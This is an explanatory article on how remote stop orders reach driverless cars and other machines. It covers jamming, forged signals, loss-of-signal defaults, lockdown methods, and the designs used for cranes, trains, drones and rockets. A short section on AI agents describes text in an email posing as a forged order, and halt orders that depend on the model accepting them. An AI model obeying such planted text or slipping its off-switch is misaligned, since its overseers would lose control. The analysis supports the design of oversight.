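# Stopping autonomous systems from a distance: jamming, forged signals, and what automated vehicles suggest about AI off-switches

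## What is a remote halt channel, and how can it fail?

A remote halt channel is the whole path by which an outside party's decision to stop a machine reaches that machine and takes effect. Driverless taxis depend on one. Company staff monitor the cars from an office, which California allows to be in another country, and can order a car to stop. Software that acts on its own also needs a halt channel, though the path is different. The channel can fail by letting a machine keep going after someone has told it to stop, or by stopping it when nobody has.

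Firefighters in San Francisco have had to deal with driverless cars entering emergency scenes. In February 2023, as dozens of fire trucks raced to a blaze near Golden Gate Park, a car with nobody inside approached the area that police were cordoning off, and an officer shouted at it to go back (Kerr, 2023, *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*). Another robotaxi entered a fire scene and parked with a tyre on a hose. According to Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*, crews would first try to reach the company's remote operator, who could sometimes move the car. If that failed, they waited for the company to send a person, and one firefighter smashed a window. In a 2026 statement on the website of the county transportation authority, SFCTA, the city's fire chief, Dean Crispen, still described "challenges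 involving autonomous vehicles" at several large emergencies.

### From the fire chief to the car

Suppose a fire chief wants every driverless car off a street near a big fire. That decision is the first link in the halt channel, and in California many people may make it. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, includes dispatchers, firefighters, paramedics and police among "emergency response officials".

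The company also has to know that the message comes from such an official and not from a prankster. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) deals with this partly by advance arrangement. Once an official gives notice that they want to send such messages, the company has 30 business days to supply everything the official needs to begin.

Transmission takes two steps. First, the chief sends the company a geofencing directive, an official electronic order for automated vehicles to leave or avoid an area identified by street address, intersection or coordinates. The company must then "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes. This wording requires the company to send an instruction but not to ensure that the cars receive it, which depends on the wireless network in that area at the time.

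A car that receives the instruction must then accept it, which means checking that it is genuine and applies to this car. Next, the software executes the instruction by steering and braking. The final link is a safe state, somewhere the car can sit without making matters worse. A car that stops in front of the fire engine has executed the instruction but has not reached a safe state.

The channel can also fail at a step that doesn't use radio, such as a phone call. During the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, dispatchers called the robotaxi company Waymo 31 times to get stopped cars moved, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

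Someone standing beside the car can bypass most of this. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that when a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on March 1, 2026, a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving. But clearing a whole street this way would take an officer for each car.

### What the order has to stop

In an automated vehicle, a remote halt channel leads to the automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. California's definition of that task includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing destinations or scheduling trips. So even a car that needs no help with driving gets its destinations and schedule from elsewhere, and a halt order can arrive the same way. Many fleets also have remote assistants, who respond to a vehicle's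 requests for information or guide it when its system can't determine what to do. California lets these assistants give a car new goals or tell it to fall back to a stop.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At level 3, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when the system reaches its limits. At levels 4 and 5, the system has to cope with its own failures, and cars at these levels can drive with no one inside. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

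A level 4 or 5 car need not have a steering wheel or pedals. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) examines how governments might hold such cars in place during an emergency, though none is known to have done so. Goodall observes that a person who takes manual control can defeat each of the methods considered. In a car without controls, passengers cannot drive away from a mistaken stop or brake if a genuine order fails to arrive, and a police officer in the road cannot take the wheel. Removing the controls therefore makes a remote halt channel more powerful, but it also prevents people from correcting its mistakes. Goodall adds that passengers who have never driven may be unable to use the controls even where a car has them.

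The stopped state that such a car should reach is called the minimal risk condition. California's DMV defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". Which stopped state qualifies depends on the place and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances, might halt on the spot.

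It is less clear whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to split the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best stop the driving system can manage, given its own faults and the state of the vehicle and the road. The "expected" condition is the best stop that the rest of the vehicle and the road would allow if the driving system had no faults. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane meets both conditions, since no driver could do better. If hitting a deer destroys the sensors and the car can no longer detect whether its way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may meet the attainable condition but not the expected one. Without some such distinction, the definition is circular, because every system reaches whatever state it is able to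 reach.

The definition of stopping matters in practice because forty cars that halt in their lanes near a fire have all carried out the command, and each is stable and stopped, but the fire engine still cannot get through. California classes an event as a "vehicle immobilization", which the company must report, if a car stopped in a live lane cannot continue and someone has to retrieve it. The state's geofencing directive avoids some of this problem by instructing cars to leave or avoid an area, but a car needs a working route out to comply.

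### Jamming, spoofing and the two wrong outcomes

Jamming is interference that keeps a machine from receiving a genuine signal. Spoofing means presenting a false signal, or false surroundings, that the machine accepts as genuine. In their *Review of cyber security best practices for inclusion in CAV safety cases* for the British government, Stuttard, Forrest and colleagues (2022) note that jamming can affect any wireless network, including satellite positioning. They consider spoofed positioning signals potentially more threatening than jammed ones, because jamming may disable a vehicle while spoofing may send it somewhere else. That ranking suits navigation but applies less well to a halt channel, where blocking an order to stop can leave a car driving into the place it should avoid.

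Spoofing can be done without a transmitter. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A real message can also mislead a vehicle if someone records it and presents it again later, which is called a replay attack. Stuttard and colleagues give the example of a car that changes route after receiving a true report of a collision ahead, then changes route again when an attacker repeats the report.

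The same attack can cause either a missed stop, which is a genuine order to stop that does not take effect, or a false stop, which is a halt that no authorised person ordered. Both can also happen without an attacker. A tunnel or a dead phone mast can block an order just as a jammer can. In the December 2025 blackout, when traffic signals went dark, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times without anyone telling them to.

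### What should silence mean?

A driverless car receives no stop order for nearly all of its working life, usually because nobody has sent one. But it would also receive nothing if a jammer had blocked the order. Engineers can distinguish the two cases up to a point with a heartbeat, a regular message whose absence shows that the receiver has lost contact. They must still choose a loss-of-signal default, which is whether a machine continues, stops or follows a fallback plan when it receives nothing.

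If silence means "continue", a jammer can prevent a stop. If silence means "stop", a jammer can cause one.

| Loss-of-signal default | Normal | Jammed | Spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence means "continue" | The car drives until a genuine order stops it. | Missed stop: the order never arrives and the car drives on. | False stop, if the car accepts a forged order. Authentication exposes the forgery. |
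| Silence means "stop" | The car drives while contact lasts and stops when ordered. | False stop: the car halts although nobody ordered it to. | False stop, if the car accepts a forged order; missed stop, if forged signs of contact keep it going after a real order fails to arrive. Authentication exposes both forgeries. |

Authentication checks that a message came from an authorised sender and was not altered, which deals with much of the right-hand column. In one common form, which Stuttard and colleagues describe, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the computation and checks that the tags match. A forger without the key cannot produce a matching tag. A replayed message would still pass because its tag is genuine, so the receiver also needs a time stamp or something similar to show that the message is fresh.

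None of this helps when the signal is jammed, because the tag only proves who sent a message that has arrived. Strict checking can also cause missed stops, because the car will reject a command from a real chief whose credentials have lapsed, just as it would reject one from an impostor.

A fallback plan makes the choice between stopping and continuing less stark. A car that loses contact might use its own sensors to finish a manoeuvre, find a place out of traffic and stop there. This is far better than slamming on the brakes, but a jammer can still cause the stop. If the plan is to complete the trip instead, a jammer can block a halt order until the trip ends. Spare communication links make jamming harder, but someone must still decide what the car does if all of them fail. For cars without a driver, California requires a redundant network and continuous monitoring of the link. It asks the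 manufacturer to describe what the car can do if the link fails, but lets the company choose the default.

### Can the sender know that the order arrived?

The chief would at least like to know which cars have received the message. Engineering cannot remove one limit on this knowledge, which computer scientists usually explain with a story about two generals. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a version in which two divisions camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will.

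General A sends "attack at dawn". A cannot count on B until a reply comes back, so B sends one. Now B cannot count on A until B learns that the reply got through, and so on. Halpern and Moses show that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan works with a certain number of deliveries and no plan works with fewer. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two always attack together, the other general must then attack even if it did not arrive. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the supposition. As *Common knowledge revisited* puts it, any correct protocol "guarantees that neither general ever attacks". This holds even on a night when every message gets through, because the generals must allow for the possibility that one was lost.

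A halt order is an easier problem than a joint attack because the car can stop without waiting to learn whether the chief knows it has stopped. An authentic reply that reaches the chief proves that the order arrived, but no protocol can guarantee that the reply will get through. If 40 cars should have received the order and 37 have answered, the other three may be parked with dead transmitters or still driving towards the hoses, and the chief's screen looks the same in both cases. Sending the order again makes it more likely, but never certain, that the order and the reply get through. The car can't tell from its own reply whether the chief received it.

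### AI agents

The same links apply to an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps without human approval. Someone must decide to stop the agent and show the right to do so, and the order must then reach the software that runs it, pass that software's checks and take effect. A lost network connection can block the order as jamming would, and a line of text in an email can act as a forged order if the agent takes it for an instruction from its owner. Two of the links look weaker than they do for vehicles. Acceptance may depend on the model itself if the order comes as a message for the model to read rather than a command to the computer it runs on. The safe state is also harder to define, since a stopped agent may leave a payment half made or another program running on a different machine. One proposed remedy, the dead man's switch, halts a machine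 unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. That puts the agent in the table's second row, where anyone who can block the renewal can stop the work.

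## How could authorities stop every automated vehicle in an area?

A government might need to halt all the driverless cars in a city at once, which is a larger problem than keeping them away from one fire. Goodall, a civil engineer, considers this problem in his July 2024 preprint on lockdowns, which are emergency orders that restrict movement across a whole area. He imagines a future in which most cars drive themselves and many have no steering wheel. He describes four ways to impose a lockdown on such cars: jam their wireless links, close roads on the maps they use, put out cones and tape that they will obey, or ask the companies that run them to stop them.

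Goodall tested none of these. He relied on past lockdowns, published descriptions of the vehicles and some arithmetic. The preprint is labeled "Under review", but no journal appears to have published it.

### Boston, April 2013

Goodall's case study is the search for the Boston Marathon bombers. On April 15, 2013, two bombs near the finish line killed three spectators and injured hundreds. The two suspects later killed a police officer in Cambridge and exchanged fire with police in Watertown, seven kilometres from the bombing. One of them escaped. By 2 a.m. on April 19, residents were getting automated phone calls and notes on their doors advising them to stay inside. Shortly after 8 a.m., Governor Deval Patrick asked everyone in the Boston area to remain indoors.

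People were free to ignore this request, but few seem to have done so, since reporters found the streets nearly empty. Public transport stopped, almost all businesses and universities closed, and for part of the day officials ordered taxis off the road. The request ended shortly after 6 p.m., about 16 hours after the first calls. Later, a Watertown resident found the injured suspect in a boat in his backyard, outside the 20 blocks that police had cordoned off. It is hard to tell how much the empty streets helped.

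In a survey of 500 Massachusetts residents, 91% approved of the government's actions. National opinion was more divided. In a poll that the Washington Post ran during the lockdown, 48% worried that the government would go too far and 41% that it would not go far enough. Some commentators doubted that the request was voluntary, because the governor had announced that businesses "will remain closed until further notice".

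### What a lockdown costs

American authorities had hunted for the Oklahoma City bombers in 1995, the Atlanta Olympics bomber in 1996 and the Washington-area snipers in 2002 without locking down a city. Goodall thinks cost is one reason governments avoid lockdowns. He puts Boston's economic losses for the day at $240 million to $333 million in one passage and $250 million to $330 million in another, and notes that much of the lost revenue was only delayed.

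A lockdown also takes many people to enforce. Goodall, citing a 2015 article in The Atlantic, says 19,000 National Guard troops deployed to Boston during the lockdown. He also estimates how many police it would take to enforce one without the Guard. Boston has one sworn officer for every 317 residents, so with alternating 12-hour shifts, one is on duty for every 634. His standard for crowd control is one officer for every 100 people, which would require about six times as many police. The city already spends a fifth of its payroll on police. But the standard comes from an Australian monograph on crowd controllers and patrons, and people at home need less watching than a crowd.

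A government without that many officers has to rely on the public's consent or keep the lockdown short or small. Goodall worries that automation could remove this limit. If most cars drive themselves and their passengers can't take over, a few phone calls or a stack of traffic cones might replace thousands of troops. He warns that governments may then impose lockdowns more often, for longer and over wider areas.

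Automation would reduce only part of the cost, however. It could replace officers at roadblocks, but closed shops would lose the same sales no matter how the government kept customers at home. The $240 million to $333 million was a loss of this kind. Boston also doesn't support the argument well, because people there stayed off the streets when asked.

Whatever method it used, a government would need the legal power to keep people off the roads. Goodall explains that the US Constitution generally protects travel between states, though governments can limit that right in an emergency, and that courts disagree about travel within a state. Courts have upheld local curfews during riots and civil disorder when officials gave reasonable notice. Massachusetts requires two hours' notice for a curfew imposed by a mayor or city manager, so a mayor there would have to wait even if he or she could stop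 every car within minutes.

### Disrupting the wireless link

Goodall's study treats jamming and spoofing as ways for a government to stop automated vehicles. Security engineers usually worry that jamming will block a genuine stop order and that spoofing will fake one.

Jamming wireless links works only if the cars stop when they lose their connection. Goodall thinks they might because most automated driving systems use these links to reach remote staff, learn about road conditions and update their maps. But he describes this communication as "occasional", and a car that needs a link only now and then may drive well without one until it meets something it can't handle. He also mentions jamming satellite positioning, but he says most of these systems can find their position by comparing lidar readings with a stored map, so losing the satellite signal might not stop them.

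If the cars keep driving when jammed, the authorities have only blocked their own orders. Jamming also affects everyone else nearby. The FCC (2020), the US communications regulator, warns that jammers can prevent emergency calls and interfere with public safety communications, and a city would have good reason to keep both working during a manhunt.

Authorities could jam vehicles without the car companies' cooperation, but in the United States they would need federal authorisation. The Communications Act of 1934 prohibits wilful interference with licensed radio communications, and offenders can face fines and prison. According to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Reiterates Jammer Prohibition*, the regulator reminded state and local authorities in December 2014 that local police have no independent authority to use jammers and that only federal agencies may apply for authorisation. A mayor who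 wanted to jam a city's robotaxis would therefore have to persuade a federal agency to do it. Goodall reports that sources acknowledged the use of jammers at the 2009 presidential inauguration as a defence against remote-controlled bombs.

Congress has since made an exception for drones. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence authorisation law for 2026, lets state and local bodies jam a threatening drone's signal or otherwise disable it from a distance, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Federal departments issued a rule to implement the act in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that police and prison agencies may now detect and track drones and, in some cases, disable or seize them. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider its part in this, arguing that an FCC ruling departs from the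 commission's earlier interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Agencies Establish Framework for State, Local Counter-Drone Operations* (2026).

Prisons may also get an exception. In September 2025 the regulator proposed letting state and local prisons jam contraband phones, which was illegal at the time (FCC, 2025). In May 2026 two members of Congress were still urging it to act, despite objections from AT&T, Verizon and CTIA (Rep. David Kustoff's office, *Sen. Cotton, Rep. Kustoff Pressure FCC's Carr to Allow Mobile Phone Jamming*, 2026). Neither exception would cover cars, and the phone companies would probably object more strongly to jamming a whole district than to jamming inside a prison.

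### Closing roads on the map

An automated vehicle may use a navigation map to plan its route. It may also use a high-definition map, a detailed record of the street that the software compares with lidar readings to locate the car and identify fixed objects. Goodall suggests that governments could have roads closed on either map. If a road were closed on the navigation map, the car would plan a route around it. On the high-definition map, the provider could insert a "digital fence" that the car would not cross even if its sensors showed a clear road.

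Goodall's abstract calls this "spoofing road closures", but the word fits only some cases. If officials have lawfully closed a street, a map that shows it as closed is accurate. Spoofing would be showing a concrete barrier where there is none. The car would stay out either way, but the map provider might see a large difference, since only the false barrier requires it to falsify its own product.

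Authorities may need little cooperation from mapping services to report real road closures, because transport agencies already send these automatically. Goodall also thought governments would need only a handful of partners, citing a 2020 report that Apple and Alphabet, which owns Google Maps and Waze, had near-complete control of the navigation software market. But a closure in a phone app affects only cars whose software uses that app's data. Officials would still have to go to any robotaxi company that controls its own maps.

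In spring 2026, Waymo restricted its fleet after finding that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. As an interim remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated the cars' maps. All affected cars had the update by April 20, according to the recall notice from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo didn't need anyone's permission because it owned all the cars, as it stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The episode is good evidence that a company can use maps to restrict a whole fleet, but weaker evidence that it could do so in an emergency, when the update would have to reach every car in minutes.

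Closing roads on the map also relies on the wireless link, so it is hard to combine with jamming. If officials jammed the area first, they would block their own map update. If they updated the map first, they could not reopen the roads until they stopped jamming. Goodall does not discuss what a car should do if it is already inside the area when every road around it closes.

He cites no law against closing a road on a map. The legal question would more likely be whether officials had the power to close the road.

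### Cones and tape

Goodall's cheapest method is to close roads with simple barriers, which takes no radio or help from a company. Developers program automated vehicles to respect road closures, so a single traffic cone or a strip of police tape might be enough to close a road, even with no officer there. Police and road crews already close streets this way, so the legal position is simpler than for jamming. Someone would still have to place a barrier at every entrance to the area, and cars already inside could keep driving until they reached one.

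The method assumes that the cars will recognise a barrier and not drive past it. Waymo's record in 2026 makes this doubtful. On six occasions in April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo reported these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, and said that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

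Waymo finished installing new software on those vehicles by June 29, but the problem came back. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, and that none of them caused a collision or an injury. One of the two November recalls concerns these incidents, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand.

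Most streets in a city lockdown would be slower than the freeways where the construction-zone failures happened, but such failures also happen off freeways. In July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to developers about automated vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*. A robotaxi may freeze when a protester puts a cone on its hood but still drive between the cones that close a lane. Officials who relied on cones would have to expect some cars to get through, and could not tell in advance which ones.

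### Asking the companies

The remaining method is to ask the companies to stop their own cars. Goodall assumed there would be few of them, citing 2023 figures in which Waymo and Cruise accounted for 99% of driverless miles in California. General Motors has since stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, leaving Waymo as the clear market leader. According to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), Waymo currently deploys its automated vehicles only in fleets, so an agreement with one company could cover most of the driverless cars in an American city. This would change if people bought their own driverless cars, because a manufacturer might not have the same right to stop a car it had sold.

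Goodall mentions a precedent for cooperation in a crisis, when YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and Reddit worked with police to remove a video of the Christchurch mosque shooting within minutes of its posting. The comparison is loose, because those companies were deleting files from their own computers, whereas a robotaxi company has to reach moving vehicles over a phone network and find somewhere for each to stop.

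Events in California in November 2026 are closer to what he had in mind. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles added a restriction to Waymo's permit that barred it from every freeway in the state from November 11, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Although the order applied only to California, Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every other market too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

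So a government has used its power over a company to remove a whole fleet from one type of road. This fell far short of a lockdown, because the cars kept serving ordinary streets and the restriction took effect two days after the November 9 incidents. Although that is quick for a regulator, it would be slow in a manhunt. California's geofencing directive gives emergency officials a faster way to make a request covering a smaller area. In other states, a company might help voluntarily, but officials' power to compel it would depend on state law and the terms of any permit.

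Even a willing company could fail to stop every car, because some might not receive its instruction. Stranded passengers might also try to get around the order by asking the company's remote staff to drive them out. Goodall doubts that this would work on a large scale, because the staff or their employer might refuse, the government might block the link, and there would be too few operators for a whole city.

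### How much traffic would stop?

When Goodall wrote, he could cite one driverless taxi service, which operated in four American cities and had driven a little over 7.1 million miles. By late November 2026, Waymo's cars were driving about 6 million driverless miles a week, according to FutureSearch. The recalls that month covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's whole fleet. Waymo does not publish fleet sizes for each city, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's September estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix.

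These fleets are large for a company to halt at once, but they make up a small part of a city's traffic. Waymo's entire national fleet would be about 3% of the 147,000 vehicles that Goodall estimates are on the road in Boston at any moment. The company reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), but those would be spread over many cities. For now, a government that stopped every automated vehicle in an area would still need requests and roadblocks for the human drivers.

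## What happens to a stop order when the signal is jammed?

When a jammer blocks a stop order, the car does whatever its designers programmed it to do when it loses the signal. Makers of cranes, trains, drones and rockets have faced the same decision and chosen different defaults.

### Why a nearby signal drowns a distant one

A radio signal weakens as it spreads. In open space, it is a hundred times weaker at ten times the distance, and buildings weaken it further. A receiver can recover a message only if the signal is strong enough compared with the noise and interference that arrive with it. The phone mast that carries a stop order may be a kilometre from the car, so a jammer at the kerb can block the order with less power than the mast uses.

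A jammed receiver may lose some messages, get others late or get none at all, according to Malik (2026) in *On the evaluation of the impact of jamming attacks*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

Neither encryption nor authentication helps against jamming, because both work only on a message that the receiver has already recovered. Earlier studies that Malik cites, including one on remotely operated surgical robots, reached the same conclusion.

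In one experiment, encryption even made a video link more sensitive to jamming. Malik and three co-authors jammed a live link inside a shielded chamber to represent one between a surveillance drone and an automated shuttle that carries logs out of a forest. A simple protocol, which sends data without checking that it arrives, kept a better picture and permanently lost fewer frames than a more elaborate one that resends missing data. The elaborate protocol delivered more perfect frames but was more sensitive to jamming, especially with encryption switched on. Malik attributes this to the extra computation and stricter handling of data. The finding comes from a single fixed set-up and may not apply to a stop order, which is far smaller than a video stream.

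### Machines that stop when the signal stops

Factories and building sites have used wireless controls for years, and their standard for lost signals is strict. *Safety of machinery* (2017), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62745, distinguishes an "active stop", in which the operator's handset sends a stop signal, from a "passive stop", in which the machine halts because it has received no valid signal. A flat battery, an operator walking out of range, or interference could cause a passive stop.

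Every wireless control system under the standard must stop the machine automatically when valid signals cease. The manufacturer declares how long the machine will wait before stopping, based on a risk assessment, but the wait should not exceed half a second. An active stop, in which the handset sends a stop command, is quicker because it avoids this wait. Some handsets send a stop command and then go silent. If interference blocks the command, the loss of signal still stops the machine, so a jammer can't easily prevent a stop, though it can cause an unnecessary one.

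The standard also requires that the machine not start moving again by itself when contact returns. Someone has to take a deliberate step, such as releasing a control and pressing it again. Otherwise, a crane with an intermittent signal could lurch back into motion while someone stood under the load. A wireless emergency stop must also meet the relevant parts of ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, and IEC requires it to be available at all times.

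Stopping when the signal goes silent suits most machinery because a halted machine, such as a conveyor belt, rarely endangers anyone. But a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, so its designers have more reason to wait before treating silence as a lost connection.

### How long should a car wait?

Suppose a car should receive a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds, and each one has an independent 1% chance of being lost. A car that stopped at the first missing heartbeat would stop about every ten seconds. If it waits for three misses in a row, the chance of such a run starting at any given heartbeat is about 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At 36,000 heartbeats an hour, that is about one false stop in every 28 hours of driving. The car reacts to a real loss of contact in about 0.3 seconds, during which it travels 4.5 metres at a speed of 15 metres per second (54 km/h).

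Each further miss that the car tolerates adds 0.1 seconds and 1.5 metres to its reaction, and makes false stops a hundred times rarer. If the car stops after five misses, it reacts in 0.5 seconds, travels 7.5 metres in that time, and makes one false stop in about 280,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make roughly 360 false stops a day if the cars stopped after three misses, and one every four weeks if they stopped after five. The extra three metres matter little, since the car would need 37.5 metres to stop when braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared.

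These rates are optimistic because real losses come in bursts. A car that drives behind a lorry or into an underpass loses many messages in a row. Suppose the network still loses 1% of messages overall, but after each lost message there is a 50% chance of losing the next.

| Misses before stopping | Reaction time | Distance at 15 m/s | False stops per vehicle, independent losses | False stops per vehicle, losses in bursts |
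|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 4.5 m | one in 28 hours | 45 an hour |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 6 m | one in 2,800 hours | about 22 an hour |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 7.5 m | one in 280,000 hours | about 11 an hour |

The even chance is only an illustrative assumption, but it would change the rule from one that almost never fails to one that makes the car undriveable. To get false stops back below one every 28 hours, the car would have to wait for 14 misses, which would take 1.4 seconds, and it would travel 21 metres in that time. An engineer therefore needs to measure how long the gaps last on the actual roads, because the average loss rate is a poor guide to their length.

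A longer wait doesn't help against a jammer who keeps transmitting. If the interference outlasts the wait, every car in range that treats silence as "stop" will halt at nearly the same time. As the San Francisco blackout showed, cars that halt together can block the streets that emergency crews need.

### Tests of a remotely driven vehicle

A few researchers have measured what a vehicle does when its link degrades. Malik and colleagues tested the real control software from Roboauto, a company that makes remote-driving systems, with a simulated vehicle and a simulated wireless link. If messages arrived more than 150 milliseconds late, the software applied the brakes fully until the delay returned to normal. If it received no messages for 1.5 seconds, it stopped the vehicle and ended the connection.

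The team delayed messages in 1,680 tests and blocked them completely in another 23. About 45% of the delay tests ended in disconnection and 31% in braking. Another 7% produced small changes in speed, and 16% had no noticeable effect. These percentages reflect the delays the team chose, so they are not estimates of how often a vehicle on a real network would stop. The outcome depended mostly on the length of the delay, as the designers intended. Delays below 150 milliseconds had no effect, while those above 1.5 seconds led to disconnection.

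All 23 tests with a complete block ended in disconnection within about three seconds. This makes the vehicle safer for anyone in front of it, but it also lets an attacker stop it every time by blocking the link. In some tests the safety mechanisms acted slightly earlier or later than intended, which the researchers blamed on processing delays and on the simulation. The simulated network ran faster than the vehicle's software, so the researchers had to calibrate one against the other.

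Nobody appears to have published a comparable test with robotaxis on open streets, partly for legal reasons. Malik notes that European rules require special permits and controlled facilities even for jamming research. A robotaxi might react differently, since it may need its link only occasionally.

### Trains: permission with a limit

European train control lets each country choose what a train does by default when it loses radio contact. In the level 2 system, a control centre beside the line radios each train a "movement authority", which is permission to travel as far as a certain point. Each railway sets the maximum time, in seconds, that a train may go without a safe radio message (European Railway Agency's *T_NVCONTACT*). European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, lists three possible reactions once that time has passed: the train trips,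 applies its service brake or does nothing.

A trip is the most drastic of these because it applies the emergency brake until the driver acknowledges the trip, according to the European Railway Agency's *Trip / Post Trip (TR)*. The service brake is gentler and releases once the train has stopped, or earlier if a new message arrives. If the train stops and receives no new authority, the driver must wait for the signaller's permission before going on.

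A train that does nothing when it loses the signal still has a limit, which is the end of its last movement authority. If it passes that point, the equipment on board trips it without any message from the control centre. A jammer could still cause a missed stop by blocking an emergency message while the train was inside its authorised stretch, but the train could not run on indefinitely. Proposals for AI chips with expiring licences rest on a similar idea.

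The railways also take account of where a train is when it loses contact. They identify "radio holes", where they expect no signal, and the European Railway Agency handbook applies the three reactions only outside them. A robotaxi company could mark tunnels on its maps in the same way. This would avoid many false stops, but an order sent to a car in a tunnel would then take effect only after the car came out.

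The rest of this approach would be harder to copy in cars. A train runs on a track that a signaller has reserved for it, so it can usually stop there safely. It also normally has a driver, who can talk to the signaller by voice radio if the data link fails. A driverless car that loses its link has nobody on board to make that call, except perhaps a passenger whose phone uses the same jammed network.

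### Drones and rockets: decisions on board

An aircraft cannot halt in the air for long, so drone makers usually program a lost-link procedure for when the control signal is lost. A typical consumer drone climbs to a preset height, flies back to where it took off and lands. A larger unmanned aircraft follows a route its operators loaded before the flight, so air traffic controllers can predict where it will go.

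A drone's lost-link procedure, the plan it follows when it loses contact with its operators, has to work when nobody can correct it. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact during a test flight in Maryland and strayed into restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the helicopter from following its lost-link procedure. Most such procedures rely on satellite positioning, so if a jammer blocks both the control link and the satellite signal, the drone may be unable to navigate home and may have to land where it is or drift with the wind.

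Stopping a rocket in flight usually means destroying it. If it veers towards a populated area, someone must cut its engines or blow it up before it gets there. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watched the tracking data, made the decision and sent the command by radio. If the signal was lost, a stray rocket could keep flying. But a rule to destroy every rocket that lost contact could destroy a healthy one, and its cargo, because of a brief gap in reception.

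Launch companies have increasingly moved the decision to destroy a rocket from people on the ground to computers on board. Before launch, engineers load rules, such as boundaries that the rocket must not cross. During flight, the computers compare the rocket's position and speed with these rules and trigger its destruction if it breaks one. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. The system doesn't need a radio command that someone could jam, and it can act without waiting for a person. But the computers still need data on the rocket's position, and officials on the ground can no longer make an exception to the rules.

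An onboard decision can also fail to take effect immediately. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the onboard system issued the command to destroy the vehicle and the explosives fired, but the rocket tumbled for about 40 more seconds before it broke up, which was longer than its designers expected.

The rocket's method suits conditions that engineers can specify in advance, such as crossing a line on a map. A fire chief's order depends on where the fire is, so no one can program it into a car beforehand.

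### War and the link that drones no longer need

In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam drones so heavily that pilots often lose control or video before the drone reaches its target. One response has been to control drones through a long, thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until the end and can still call off an attack. But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

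Developers have also given drones software that can follow a target without a pilot. In a common version, the pilot chooses the target on a screen and the drone guides itself over the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. Jamming doesn't stop the drone because it no longer needs a link to the pilot, but this also makes it harder to recall. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target after the pilot has lost contact, nobody can tell the drone to turn away. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to build weapons that continue an attack after losing contact.

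US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, deals with part of this problem. The wording in force before 2023 required designers to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not choose and attack targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. It did not require a weapon to abandon targets already selected, so an operator who decided to call off an attack after the link failed could not rely on this clause to stop it.

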